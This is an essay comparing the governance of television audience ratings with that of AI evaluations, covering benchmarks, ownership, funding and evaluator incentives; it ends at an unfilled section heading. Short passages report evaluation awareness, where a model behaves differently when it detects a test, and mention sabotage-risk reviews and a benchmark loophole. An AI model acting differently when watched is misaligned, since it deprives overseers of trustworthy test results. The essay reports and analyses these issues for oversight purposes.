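# Who should own and govern the measurements used to judge AI systems

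## How audience ratings and AI evaluations work

Audience measurement estimates how many people watch or listen to a broadcast, and who they are. Broadcasters and advertisers have used the results to price advertising time since the 1930s. AI evaluation tests AI systems, and the companies that build them, to find out what the systems can do and what harm they might cause. It is much newer, but customers, investors and governments already act on its findings. In both fields, the measured party, meaning the broadcaster or AI developer whose product is measured, has a large stake in the result and often supplies the money, access or data used to produce it. People in broadcasting have argued about that arrangement since the early 1960s, and people in AI now argue about it too.

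### From a panel to a rating

Broadcast signals travel only one way, so a broadcaster cannot see who is watching. Measurement companies estimate the audience from a panel, a sample of households whose viewing they record. Barb (2024), which measures television audiences in Britain, reported enlarging its panel from 5,150 homes to 7,000, where about 16,000 people live.

Barb recruits these homes by region, demographic type and television platform so that together they resemble the country. A meter on each television set samples the sound and turns it into digital fingerprints, which Barb collects every night and matches against a library of programmes to identify what was on. Because the fingerprints can't show who was in the room, each member of the household presses their own button on a special remote control when they arrive and leave. Another meter, on the home's wifi router, picks up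 streaming on other devices. Barb also interviews 1,000 households a week to check that the panel still resembles the population, and adjusts the panel's weights to correct any mismatch. If the panel has too few young renters, for example, each one counts for more.

The recordings are used to calculate two figures that outsiders often confuse. *Rating the Audience* (Balnaves, O'Regan and Goldsmith, 2011), a history of the ratings business, defines a rating as the percentage of all people or households in an area who are tuned to a channel. A share is the percentage of those watching anything at the time who are tuned to that channel. In an invented country of 50 million people with a panel of 16,000, each panellist stands for 3,125 people if all count equally. When 160 panellists watch a programme, its rating is 1.0 (one per cent of the panel) and its estimated audience is 500,000. If 3,200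 panellists are watching television at that moment, its share is 5 per cent.

A different sample of 16,000 people would have produced a slightly different estimate. For a simple random sample, the standard error of a proportion *p* is √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*), or about 0.08 of a rating point here. The usual 95 per cent margin of error is then about 0.15 points either way, or about 77,000 viewers on an audience of 500,000. Real panels have somewhat larger sampling errors because people who live together tend to watch together.

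Many televisions and set-top boxes now send back data on what they play. According to Slater-Robins (2026), in *Who's Really Watching?*, Nielsen, the best-known American measurement company, combines data from more than 45 million households and 75 million devices with a panel of more than 100,000 people. Data on that scale reduce sampling error but don't show who is watching. Smriti Sharma of Comscore, a rival service, gave Slater-Robins the example of a smart television that is on for three hours. The data show exactly what was playing, but the audience might be one 25-year-old, a family of four, or nobody, if whoever switched it on has gone to make dinner. Nielsen therefore uses its panel to correct errors and biases in the device data, and Next TV's *Nielsen Plans To Make 'Big Data' Available as Currency in September* describes the panel as a "truth set". A programme's reported audience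 still depends on this fairly small number of people.

### The rating as a trading currency

A rating is useful for trade only once buyers and sellers of advertising accept the same one. In the early years of American radio, stations and advertising agencies commissioned their own studies, and each had something to sell. Peter Miller, a researcher quoted by Balnaves and colleagues, wrote that these studies "created a cacophony of incomparable audience claims". Trade became orderly when competitors agreed to rely on a common service, and the industry calls the agreed figure a trading currency. Balnaves and colleagues argue that nobody can impose such a standard, and that it develops only when rivals recognize that a common number, even with known flaws, gives the market some stability.

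Britain has one television currency, while several companies compete to provide one in the United States. TheWrap's *Nielsen’s New Ratings Method Approved by Media Rating Council* names VideoAmp, Comscore and iSpot as Nielsen's competitors. The Media Rating Council, an industry body, accredits services that meet its standards.

Advertisers commonly pay by the thousand viewers. At $20 per thousand, a spot (one advertisement in one slot) with a measured audience of 500,000 earns the broadcaster $10,000. If the measured audience is 450,000, the spot earns $9,000. In the invented country above, that difference is sixteen panellists, 144 instead of 160. Those sixteen may have gone out for the evening, or they may equally have watched the programme and forgotten to press the button. The same drop could also come from the measurement company revising its estimate of the population, which the trade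 calls a universe estimate, from 50 million to 45 million. In the last two cases, the broadcaster loses $1,000 even though the actual audience is the same. The drop is also well inside the margin of error calculated earlier, but advertisers pay on the estimate and ignore the range around it.

Balnaves and colleagues cite a figure of at least $50 million in pretax profit over a season for each prime-time rating point an American network gained or lost in 1985. Ratings also affect which shows get made. The same book describes how a sponsor turned against the western *Gunsmoke*, despite its high ratings, because the audience was too old and too rural for the sponsor's purposes. Networks sell much of their time in advance against a guaranteed audience, so even a change meant to improve accuracy can disrupt deals. When Nielsen announced seven changes of method for the end of August 2026, Rijo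 (2026) asked in *Nielsen sets August 31 for seven changes to US TV ratings currency* whether the guarantees for the autumn would hold. Nielsen warned that greater accuracy did not guarantee anyone higher ratings.

### How evaluators test an AI system

An AI evaluation also turns behaviour into a number through a series of choices. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude developer Anthropic, sets out most of the vocabulary.

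The evaluator, the organisation or team doing the testing, begins with tasks. Each task has a defined input and a criterion of success, and a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of programming ability, the model receives real bug reports from popular Python projects and has to fix the code. A fix counts only if the tests that used to fail now pass and nothing else breaks. Good tasks are hard to write. An audit of another benchmark, Terminal-Bench, showed that a task's instructions could omit where to save the work even though the grading tests checked only one location, so a capable model could fail by saving correct work elsewhere.

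Evaluators next need access to the model. An ordinary paid account may be enough for a model already on sale, but before release, outsiders get only the access the developer grants them. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes researchers sharing a single connection with a usage cap, in some cases for days when they once had weeks. Testing through the developer's own interface also reveals the test questions to the developer, a problem that MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) discusses.

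A layer of software around the model, called the scaffold or agent harness, supplies instructions and tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Anthropic points out that anyone who evaluates an "agent" is evaluating the scaffold and the model together. Two honest evaluators can therefore get different scores from the same model because one gave it better tools.

Computer code, a second AI model or human experts then grade the work. Code is fast and cheap, but unreliable on answers its authors did not foresee. On one benchmark task about booking a flight, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result, and failed the task as written. A second AI model can grade open-ended answers if people calibrate it against human judgement. Human experts are the standard for the other methods, but they are slow and expensive.

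The last choice is how to combine the results, and this is where AI evaluation most resembles the $10,000 advertising spot. Models vary from one run to the next, so evaluators run each task several times. Suppose an agent succeeds in 75 per cent of its attempts, each independent of the others. The chance that it succeeds in all of three attempts is 0.75³, or about 42 per cent, and the chance that it succeeds in at least one is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98 per cent. A developer could truthfully report 42, 75 or 98 per cent for the same agent. The right figure depends on the use. A programmer who can throw away bad attempts cares about the 98 per cent, while a bank that puts the agent in front of customers should care about the 42 per cent.

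The scores for a new model usually reach the public in a system card, a report in which the developer describes the tests made on it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, covers software engineering, knowledge work, and the model's safeguards, honesty, effect on users' wellbeing and alignment, meaning whether it pursues the aims its developer intended. A system card resembles the studies that radio stations commissioned about themselves before the industry had a currency. The work may be careful, but the developer chooses what to test and how to present the results. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests reading AI safety evaluations as scientists read a laboratory paper, by first establishing what the testers measured and then which claims that supports.

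### What the evaluations measure, and who acts on them

SWE-bench Verified is a capability benchmark, which means it measures what a model can do. Many leaderboards, the public rankings of AI systems, use benchmarks of this kind. Preference leaderboards instead rank models by users' votes. A user types a question, receives answers from two models without seeing their names, and votes for the better one. A statistical model then converts many thousands of wins and losses into ratings like those of chess players, where a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64 per cent of the time. The ranking records which answers users liked, with no separate check that they were correct.

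Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, as distinct from its skill. A typical test is a question about the right dose of a drug. The user means no harm, but a careless answer could cause some. A safety assessment of a company covers its precautions and procedures as well as its models. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, grades companies on a set of indicators with the help of an independent review panel. Developers also assess themselves. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues claim by claim about how likely the company's models are to cause catastrophic harm. These assessments produce grades or reasoned judgements, so they are harder to compare than benchmark scores and easier to dispute.

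Different people use each kind of result. Firms choosing an AI system look at capability scores, and some run their own tests; Anthropic says that a team with its own tests can adopt a new model in days while competitors spend weeks on checks. Investors watch the rankings for signs of which developer is ahead. Developers use safety evaluations to decide whether a model is ready for release and what safeguards it needs. Legislators would like to use them too. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits by AI evaluators. If audits become mandatory, an evaluation could become a condition of doing business, which a television rating has never been.

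### Why the two fields are comparable

Money depends on ratings in broadcasting, and money or permission depends on evaluation results in AI, so the measured party has a reason to care about every detail of the method. That party also holds much of the data. MediaPost's *When You're A STAR, Nielsen Lets You Synthesize Your Own Ratings* (2026) describes a Nielsen proposal to combine its panel data with streaming platforms' records, which would make the ratings depend partly on files that the platforms keep. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of the material is commercially sensitive and some could help malicious people. The company has instead given staff of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access like that of its own employees.

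AI developers have more control over independent measurement than broadcasters do. A ratings company can recruit households without any broadcaster's permission, so it keeps an independent view of the audience even when the platforms' data are poor. But an evaluator needs the developer's cooperation to examine an unreleased model or how it was trained.

### Three differences

Broadcasting is a useful guide only where the two cases are alike, and three differences between them could matter a great deal.

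When ratings overstate an audience, advertisers pay for viewers who were not there. American advertisers organised early to protect themselves by setting up their own radio ratings service, the Cooperative Analysis of Broadcasting. They kept the results from the stations, which passed around bootleg copies until the service admitted them in 1936. Miller, again in the account by Balnaves and colleagues, observed that media companies want a method that catches every viewer, while advertisers want one that detects only real viewing. Each side therefore has a reason to watch for errors that favour the other.

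The people harmed by an overly favourable AI evaluation are scattered, and most of them will never read it. They might be bystanders or the targets of a fraud that a model helped to commit. On safety claims, it is hard to find anyone in AI with both the money at stake and the bargaining power that advertisers have in broadcasting. The contrast with broadcasting has limits, though. A company that buys an AI system to write software will soon find out whether the software works. Inaccurate audience ratings can also harm scattered people. Jonathan Levy, an economist at the US Federal Communications Commission, notes in his preface to *Rating the Audience* that if ratings undercount Hispanic Americans, broadcasters may offer them fewer programmes.

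An AI model can behave differently when it detects a test, which evaluators call evaluation awareness. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the company's alignment assessment. In television ratings, the panellists may react to being measured, but the programme being sold does not. Australians who watched alone under-reported their viewing in paper diaries, partly to protect their privacy. A 1989 trial of electronic meters exposed the error, recording as much as 20 per cent more viewing time than the diaries did.

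Finally, estimates of the risk of rare catastrophes are hard to check against later results. Television ratings have no perfect check either, but a panel, device data and a rival service can each reveal errors in the others, and advertisers eventually see whether sales moved. Everyday AI failures, such as wrong answers and faulty code, also come to light through use. Very rare failures do not, and testing is a poor substitute because it takes so many trials. If a model fails with probability *p* on each trial, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1−*p*)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5 per cent gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. A thousand trials without a failure are therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about three in a thousand. Showing that a failure is rarer than one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure, all of them resembling real use.

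Developers have to rely on argument, as Anthropic does in its August 2026 risk report. It judges it "very unlikely" that its models have severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed, citing its experience with earlier models, the details of training and the results of its alignment tests. It also lists limitations, including that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. The judgement may well be sound, but outsiders have to assess it by its reasoning, because years without a disaster would be weak evidence that the risk had been as low as the company said.

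## Who owns the measurement

The owner of a measurement service usually appoints its board, decides its method and controls its data. These powers matter most when a choice of method will cost somebody money, because whoever holds them settles the dispute. Private companies and industry bodies own most audience ratings. In AI, the owners also include governments, nonprofits and developers. Each kind of owner has its own weakness, and changing the owner often replaces one weakness with another.

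### Private companies

A private ratings company answers to its shareholders, who elect the board. Its managers set the method, and the company sells access to the panel's records. Broadcasters and advertisers are customers who can complain or stop buying, but they can't vote for the board.

Nielsen has been the main source of American television ratings since 1950, when it adapted the methods it had developed for radio. Its rivals have sometimes had better ideas. In the mid-1980s AGB, a British company, brought a better meter to the United States, with a separate button for each member of the household. Nielsen introduced its own version, the People Meter, in 1987 and kept the market. AGB closed its American service the following year.

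A challenger struggles because no network can adopt a new trading currency alone. A network that switches has to persuade its advertisers to switch too, and it can no longer compare its audiences with those of earlier years. It probably also pays for both services until everyone has switched. Any new method raises some networks' audiences and lowers others', so from the start some networks oppose the challenger only because of their own results. In 2009 more than six large media companies, unhappy with Nielsen, formed an organisation to promote better measurement, but Nielsen remained the main currency.

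A company whose customers can't leave has little reason to spend more on accuracy. NDTV, an Indian news broadcaster, made this complaint in a lawsuit against Nielsen and Kantar, the owners of TAM, which then produced India's television ratings. NDTV accused TAM of favouring rival channels in return for bribes, and its owners of underfunding it. It wanted TAM to enlarge its panel from 8,000 meters to 30,000. Because sampling error falls with the square root of the sample size, almost four times as many meters would have cut the error only roughly in half. That is a large expense for a company whose customers are buying the ratings anyway. A New York court ruled that the case belonged in India and dismissed it without deciding whether the allegations were true. NDTV cancelled its TAM subscription but resubscribed in May 2014, partly because it had no other source of data.

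Customers also have no say when the company is sold or expands. VNU, a Dutch group, bought Nielsen's ratings business in 1999. In August 2026 Nielsen announced that it would buy DoubleVerify, which checks whether online advertisements reach real people in suitable places (Winslow, 2026, *Nielsen to Acquire DoubleVerify for $2.15 Billion*). If the purchase goes through, advertisers could no longer use one company's figures to check the other's.

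Arena and Artificial Analysis publish the best-known private rankings of AI models. Arena, formerly LMArena, ranks models by users' votes. It began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and became a company in 2025, when the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the university's investment office led a $100 million funding round. Andreessen Horowitz has also invested in Mistral, a French developer whose models Arena ranks. Arena sells evaluation services to developers, and Artificial Analysis sells research and testing to companies that build or use AI.

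Neither company has Nielsen's hold on its customers, because nobody prices contracts in Arena points and a developer that dislikes its rank can quote a different leaderboard. This competition limits what any one company can charge or dictate, but it also lets developers advertise whichever ranking makes them look best, as American radio stations did before they had a common audience measure. Arena's more lasting advantage may be its record of millions of votes, which would interest any developer trying to improve its rank.

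### Industry bodies

A joint industry committee, run by broadcasters, advertisers and agencies, gives customers votes that a private company doesn't. The BBC, ITV and the Institute of Practitioners in Advertising (IPA), which represents agencies, set up an early example, Britain's Barb, in 1981. Channel 4, Channel 5 and Sky became owners in 1999, the advertisers' association ISBA has had a voice on the board since 2008, and the broadcaster UKTV joined in 2017 with its own seat (Barb, 2017). A seat doesn't necessarily mean ownership. Thinkbox's *Barb the gold standard in media research* lists only the BBC, ITV, Channel 4, Channel 5, Sky and the IPA as owners.

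Barb is a not-for-profit company limited by guarantee, according to The Media Leader's *Barb*, so it has members instead of shareholders. In 2016, six organisations underwrote the service and sat on its board, according to BARB's *Future Into View Overview*. Barb hires research firms to run the panel and the meters. If one of them does poor work, the board can replace it and keep the currency, an option that Nielsen's American customers have never had.

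Five of those six underwriters were broadcasters, and only the IPA represented the buyers of advertising. A board of rivals is a good check on errors that favour one member, but a weak check on errors that favour them all. If a new method overstated ITV's audience at Sky's expense, Sky would have the data, a seat on the board and a reason to object, so the mistake would be unlikely to last. But if the meters overstated all viewing by 5 per cent, every commercial broadcaster would gain, and only the agencies and advertisers would have a reason to complain. The BBC is a partial exception because it sells no advertising in Britain, although it also likes to report large audiences.

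India adopted the joint model to replace TAM. Broadcasters and advertisers began discussing a Broadcast Audience Research Council (BARC) in 2006 or 2007 and settled its final structure in 2012. exchange4media's *IBF, ISA & AAAI join hands once again for BARC* (2012) lists shares of 60 per cent for the broadcasters' association and 20 per cent each for the advertisers' and agencies' associations. BARC's earlier form, from 2008, did not include the agencies. Broadcasters were to hold 60 per cent and advertisers 40, according to afaqs' *IBF ISA AAAI formally launch BARC*, so the agencies' 20 per cent came entirely from the advertisers' share.

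The advertisers may have lost a veto because of the change. Indian company law normally requires a simple majority for ordinary shareholder decisions and three-quarters of the votes cast for changes to a company's constitution. If votes followed shares, the advertisers' 40 per cent under the 2008 plan would have let them block a constitutional change on their own. With 20 per cent, they would need the agencies' support. The broadcasters could win any ordinary vote on their own under either plan, provided they agreed with one another.

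BARC, India's television ratings body, launched its ratings in April 2015, after a period in which most broadcasters had given up data from TAM, an earlier ratings service, and had no replacement. It now measures a country of about 210 million television households from a panel of more than 55,000. When rival news channels accused Republic TV of inflating its audience and asked BARC to withhold its figures, BARC published them anyway, and several leading English-language channels left the service. Such a dispute is awkward for a body owned by competitors, because withholding the figures would have meant punishing one member on the word of its rivals, while publishing them looked to the rivals like tolerating a cheat.

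ISBA, the British advertisers' association, created a measurement service called Origin to cover television and online platforms together. *Fifty5Blue in talks to invest in Origin* (Advanced Television, 2026) reports that ISBA intends to keep a majority of the shares while bringing in an outside investor, and that advertisers' priorities are to guide the strategy. Almost 70 organisations support the service, including the media companies whose audiences it measures. An advertiser-owned measure is less likely to overstate audiences, though broadcasters may suspect that it undercounts viewers. AI has no obvious equivalent, because its customers have not organised as the advertisers did.

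MLCommons, a consortium of companies, universities and other organisations, is the nearest thing AI has to Barb. Its best-known benchmarks, MLPerf, measure the speed of AI hardware and software. Companies run the tests on their own machines, and competitors review one another's results before publication. This works for the same reason that Sky is a useful member of Barb. Nvidia has a strong incentive to find a mistake in a result from AMD, its rival in AI chips. MLCommons has since added AILuminate, which grades how often a model gives hazardous answers. On safety, the rivals' interests partly coincide, because they all benefit if the test makes AI models in general look safe. Bystanders who might be harmed have no representative in the consortium to object.

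Competitors who govern a common measure also run a legal risk. Antitrust law forbids rivals to agree on prices or output, or to combine to keep others out of the market, and a technical committee can be used to exclude others in this way. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and attend its annual meeting, where the recruits helped vote down approval of a competitor's plastic conduit. The US Supreme Court held that following the letter of the association's rules did not make the manufacturers immune from antitrust liability.

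A benchmark run by the largest AI developers could hurt a small one in the same way, for instance by requiring a test that only large companies can afford. Open membership, published criteria and staff who keep each company's confidential data from the others reduce this danger. But AI safety tests raise a further problem because they could be used to decide whether a product is released, while television ratings only count viewers after the broadcast. If rival developers agreed not to release any model that scored badly on a shared safety test, they would be agreeing to withhold products from sale. Even if the agreement were very much in the public interest, a court might ask whether it restricted output.

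### Governments

A government can control a measurement without owning it. India's information ministry set the guidelines under which the industry created BARC. In July 2026 the ministry ordered BARC to suspend ratings for all kinds of channels, including entertainment and sport, according to the newspaper Madhyamam (2026). The restriction had previously covered only news.

After the order, BARC's shareholders still owned the ratings service, but it could not publish ratings. In late September, Kevin Vaz of the broadcaster JioStar complained that the lack of credible data was causing uncertainty in the festive season, a crucial time for advertising, according to Business Standard's *M&E industry urges MIB to restore release of BARC audience ratings* (2026). The ministry was still examining the matter on 1 October, according to Gaurav Dwivedi, the chief executive of Prasar Bharati, in Hindustan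 Times' *BARC ratings suspension* (2026). Prasar Bharati is India's public broadcaster and competes for viewers with the private channels that wanted the ratings restored.

The ministry is introducing a policy that sets no limit on the number of ratings agencies. Business Standard's *India may get multiple TV ratings agencies* (2026) reported that BARC was seeking registration under the policy, and that TAM India, whose ratings BARC had replaced, had also applied. Competition might cure the neglect that NDTV complained of, but it would also revive the old problem of rival numbers, because two agencies can follow the policy and still report different audience figures for the same programme. Ravindra Singh, an executive at the agency Efficacy Worldwide, told the paper that agencies would have to explain whether a gap between two figures came from the measurement or from the audience. Broadcasters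 and advertisers may also find it harder to take a common position with the ministry once several services are registered.

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are owned outright by their governments, which set their budgets and priorities. Both had "safety" in their names until 2025, when the governments dropped the word. A public institute doesn't need to sell anything to developers, and it can draw on secret knowledge of weapons or cyberattacks that no private evaluator could obtain. The weakness of state ownership is that the government has interests of its own, including the success of its national industry.

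For example, CAISI, which is part of the US Department of Commerce, evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in 2025 and found that they lagged behind American models in performance, security and cost. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the findings as evidence that American AI dominates. The findings may well be right, but the opposite result would have been unwelcome to a department that promotes American business. The public also can't judge evaluations that a government chooses not to publish.

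In this case, outside researchers can download the models and repeat many of the tests, because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers that define a trained model. They can't do this with an unreleased American model that a government institute examines by arrangement with the developer, so the public has to trust both the government and the developer.

### Measured parties

AI developers own many of the tests used on their own products, and some of these tests are good. OpenAI produced SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark described earlier, by having software developers check tasks from an older academic benchmark and remove the faulty ones. Rivals such as Anthropic adopted it. They didn't need to trust OpenAI very much, because the tasks were public and anyone could run them.

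The owner's position is stronger when others need its permission or its servers. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) gives the example of RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used test of hateful and abusive language. The test relies on Perspective, a Google service, to score each answer, and Perspective is due to close. Researchers who want to keep using the test will need a different scorer, and they will not be able to compare the new results directly with the old ones. Because they depend on a part that Google owns, its closure disrupts their work even if Google intends no harm.

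A developer that reports its own results can also choose which version of a model to test. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told an interviewer that the results for the company's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit", with different models used for different benchmarks (quoted in Branford and Kraft).

The best-known dispute over ownership concerns FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, hired expert mathematicians to write them. At the end of 2024, OpenAI advertised its new o3 model partly by citing its FrontierMath score. The public then learned that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. According to Branford and Kraft, OpenAI and Epoch had agreed to keep the partnership secret until o3's release, and OpenAI had promised only verbally that it would not train on the problems.

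Epoch replied that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership earlier, and admitted that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the mathematicians. It said OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and could see their solutions, except for about 50 that Epoch was holding back. Epoch also said OpenAI had agreed not to use the material for training.

Holding back solutions is a sensible precaution because a model that has seen the answers to 250 problems should do noticeably better on those than on the 50 whose answers are secret. Suppose the model can really solve a quarter of such problems. The standard error of its score is then √(0.25 × 0.75/50), or about 6 percentage points, on the secret set and about 3 points on the rest. The standard error of the difference is a little under 7 points, so chance alone would often produce a gap of up to 13 points.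 A secret set of 50 problems would therefore reveal wholesale memorisation but could easily miss an unfair advantage of 5 or 10 points, which is enough to change a ranking.

Branford and Kraft go too far in concluding that the deal "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". They give no evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems, and somebody had to pay the mathematicians. The stronger complaint is that OpenAI's interest in the benchmark was concealed. Readers of the o3 announcement could not allow for that interest because they did not know about it, and neither did many of the people who had written the questions.

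### Nonprofits

Epoch's nonprofit status did not stop a developer from owning the problems. Nonprofit status restricts what an organisation may do with its surplus but does not determine who controls it. Barb is also not run for profit, yet the companies it measures sit on its board. An evaluator such as METR has no such companies as members. Nonprofits of its kind commonly choose their own directors, so no developer or investor can vote the board out.

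No advertiser or broadcaster can vote out a nonprofit evaluator either. Barb's members can demand an explanation when a method hurts them, but users of a nonprofit's evaluations cannot formally demand one. They depend on its reputation and whatever it chooses to publish. A nonprofit also needs money and, to test unreleased models, the developer's permission, so it may be unable to run the test it thinks best even when it has full authority over its method.

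Few important television ratings have come from independent nonprofits, perhaps because broadcasters and advertisers were willing to pay for ratings themselves. AI safety evaluation has no comparable group of paying users, so donors fund some of it. If the donors lose interest, people may not notice for a while, because a leaderboard can stay online for years after its questions have become too easy to tell the best models apart.

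### Taking part and being in control

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to examine an evaluator's position, whatever its legal form. It distinguishes design authority, the power to decide what a test covers and how to score it, from infrastructure authority, control over the computing, data, funding and model access the test requires. It also separates the people who write an evaluation's rules from those who contribute tasks or translations under those rules.

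Adan and colleagues applied this scheme to twelve African AI evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. Two of these, Sunbird AI in Uganda and the South African team behind the SAfriSenti benchmark, controlled both the design and the resources, and their independence was rated high. No project that controlled only the design was rated above "partial". For example, Masakhane, an African research community, designed the Uhura benchmark but tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through their commercial interfaces, using free credits from OpenAI. Several of Uhura's authors were also affiliated with a model provider. The team had no documented right to renew the credits and test later models.

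Some African participants had no say in the design. Hospitals in five countries supplied scans for a study of AI and fetal ultrasound led from Barcelona. The study lists ten African clinicians and researchers as co-authors for collecting images, but the design and analysis took place elsewhere. The study ran on one consumer-grade graphics card, so a shortage of expensive hardware can't explain the division of labour.

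Adan and colleagues admit that part of their result follows from their definitions, because they count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. Their twelve well-documented projects are also not a representative sample. One of their coding choices is debatable. They treat a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own resource, because the donor can't withdraw it at will during the funded period, but count free credits from a provider as only partial control. That seems right while the grant lasts, but Sunbird, which used a grant from the Hewlett Foundation, would have to ask for funding again when the money ran out.

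National income can't fully explain the pattern, which also appears among wealthier evaluators. A ten-member international network of government AI institutes published three joint testing exercises in 2024 and 2025. In each one, the lead institutes also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. In the multilingual exercise, Singapore ran the tests for all ten languages on its own platform, while Kenya annotated and analysed the answers in Kiswahili. In a later exercise on AI agents, Kenya contributed new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. There is still no record of Kenya running a model, and there is none for Canada, a rich country. Published documents don't show whether either country wanted a larger role.

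The division of work left the people most able to recognise grading errors with little power to correct them. In the exercise on agents, the automated graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India, where many millions of people speak Telugu and Hindi, was not a member of the network. Kenyan staff were well placed to notice mistakes in Kiswahili, but the leading institutes controlled the graders. Adan and colleagues don't claim that this arrangement caused the errors.

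ISBA's two roles in British television illustrate the same distinction. Advertisers are represented on Barb's board, which is dominated by broadcasters, but at Origin they own the majority and can direct the strategy. Adan and colleagues suggest that every institute in a joint test should lead at least one part of it, including the scoring, and should have its own access to the models. They also want participants to be free to publish separately and to keep using the tools they helped build. An institute with those rights could repeat the test the following year without asking the leaders for permission.

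### The case for public money

Rights of this kind are of little use without the money to exercise them. Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that even honest private owners will spend too little on good benchmarks. Their argument begins with how test questions become less useful. They express a question's power to tell models apart as φ(θ − *c*)(1 − *z*), where θ is the question's difficulty, *c* is the ability of the best current models, and φ is a function that peaks when the two are equal. A question that is much too easy or much too hard gives every model the same result. The last term, *z*, is exposure, which runs from zero for a secret question to one for a question so familiar to developers or their models that the answer is no longer informative.

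As models improve, *c* rises and old questions lose their value. The replacements have to be harder, and fewer people can write them. A ratings company also has to replace panel homes, but the new households don't need to be more skilled than the old ones. Esposito and Zhang report that models surpassed human performance on SuperGLUE, a language benchmark meant to be difficult, within eighteen months of its introduction.

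Private owners receive only part of the benefit from paying for these replacements. A valid benchmark also helps customers, regulators and competing developers, most of whom pay nothing for it. Suppose that spending *I* million dollars on a benchmark produces total benefits worth 20√*I* million dollars. Society gains from extra spending until another dollar produces only a dollar of benefit, which happens when 10/√*I* = 1, or *I* = 100. An owner that captures 30 per cent of the benefit stops when 3/√*I* = 1, or *I* = 9. These figures are invented, but in Esposito and Zhang's model the owner spends too little whenever it captures less than the whole benefit.

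The state of existing benchmarks fits this account. Branford and Kraft cite a review of 445 language model benchmarks, slightly fewer than half of which came with no justification or evidence that they measured what they claimed to. More than half used a contested definition of the ability being tested, or no definition at all. Poor scientific habits could produce the same result even with adequate funding, so the review only weakly supports the economic argument.

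Esposito and Zhang's evidence on the cost of expertise comes from micro1, a company that supplies experts for AI work and benefits if clients believe expert judgement is scarce. Their model also doesn't account for developers who pay for a benchmark because they expect useful publicity or access to the questions, as well as better measurement. Private money can therefore be plentiful and still come with the wrong conditions. OpenAI's payment to Epoch produced a difficult test that might not otherwise have existed, but it also gave OpenAI rights that no neutral owner would have wanted.

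Public funding could pay for the questions without giving a developer those rights. Esposito and Zhang propose lasting public or quasi-public investment under independent governance, with a protected supply of fresh questions. They do not want ministries to write the tests. The owner would publish its procedures so that outsiders could check how it behaves, but it would keep the live questions secret, because publishing a question raises *z* and destroys the question's value.

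Their model shows that a private owner spends less than would be best for society, but not that a government would spend the right amount or avoid interfering with the results. India's ministry stopped BARC's ratings even though broadcasters, advertisers and agencies owned all of it, and a government that also funded the measurement would have another means of pressure. A public benchmark would be safer with several years' funding committed in advance, a board that ministers can't dismiss, and a legal right to publish.

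## Who pays the evaluator

In most markets for inspection, the company under inspection pays the inspector. Listed companies hire their own auditors, bond issuers pay the agencies that rate their bonds, and factories often choose the firms that sample their waste. This arrangement can bias the results even without a bribe, because the inspector wants the client to return.

### When leniency pays

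Suppose an evaluator finds a problem in a client's AI system and has to decide whether to report it in full or play it down. Let *a* be the chance that the client renews the contract after a lenient report, *b* the chance after an honest one, and *V* the profit from the renewal. If somebody exposes the leniency, which happens with probability *d*, the evaluator loses *L* in fines, reputation and other business. On average, leniency brings in *aV* − *dL* and honesty brings in *bV*. Leniency therefore pays when

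(*a* − *b*)*V* > *dL*

In an invented example, a contract brings the evaluator $2 million in profit, and the client renews nine times in ten after a lenient report but six times in ten after an honest one. The expected gain from leniency is therefore 0.3 × $2 million, or $600,000. If exposure would cost the evaluator $5 million and the chance of it is 10 per cent, the expected loss is $500,000, so leniency is more profitable by $100,000. The gain and loss are equal when the chance of exposure is 12 per cent, and at 20 per cent honesty is better by $400,000.

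Exposure is much less likely when the report concerns a rare catastrophe, for the reasons given earlier. With a 1 per cent chance of exposure, the right side falls to $50,000, so a difference of three percentage points in the chance of renewal, worth $60,000, is enough to outweigh it.

If clients drift towards lenient evaluators, strict ones shrink or close, even if no evaluator set out to win business by being lenient. People also tend to see things their client's way. Psychologists led by Max Bazerman have suggested that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial.

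A developer can distort results by choosing which ones to publish, even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose three evaluators each measure a model's score with a standard error of 3 points, and the developer publishes only the highest result. If the estimates are independent and normally distributed around the true score, the published score will be too high by an average of 0.85 standard errors, or about 2.5 points.

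Now suppose an outside body assigns evaluators at random and pays them a fixed fee. The client no longer decides whom to rehire, so *a* equals *b* and the left side is zero, however valuable the contract. Any real chance of exposure then makes honesty the better choice. But the client could still offer a bribe, and an evaluator could still save money by skipping the work. If *S* is the money saved and *B* is the bribe, leniency is still profitable when *S* + *B* > *dL*. Random assignment therefore works best when somebody also checks the reports.

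### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

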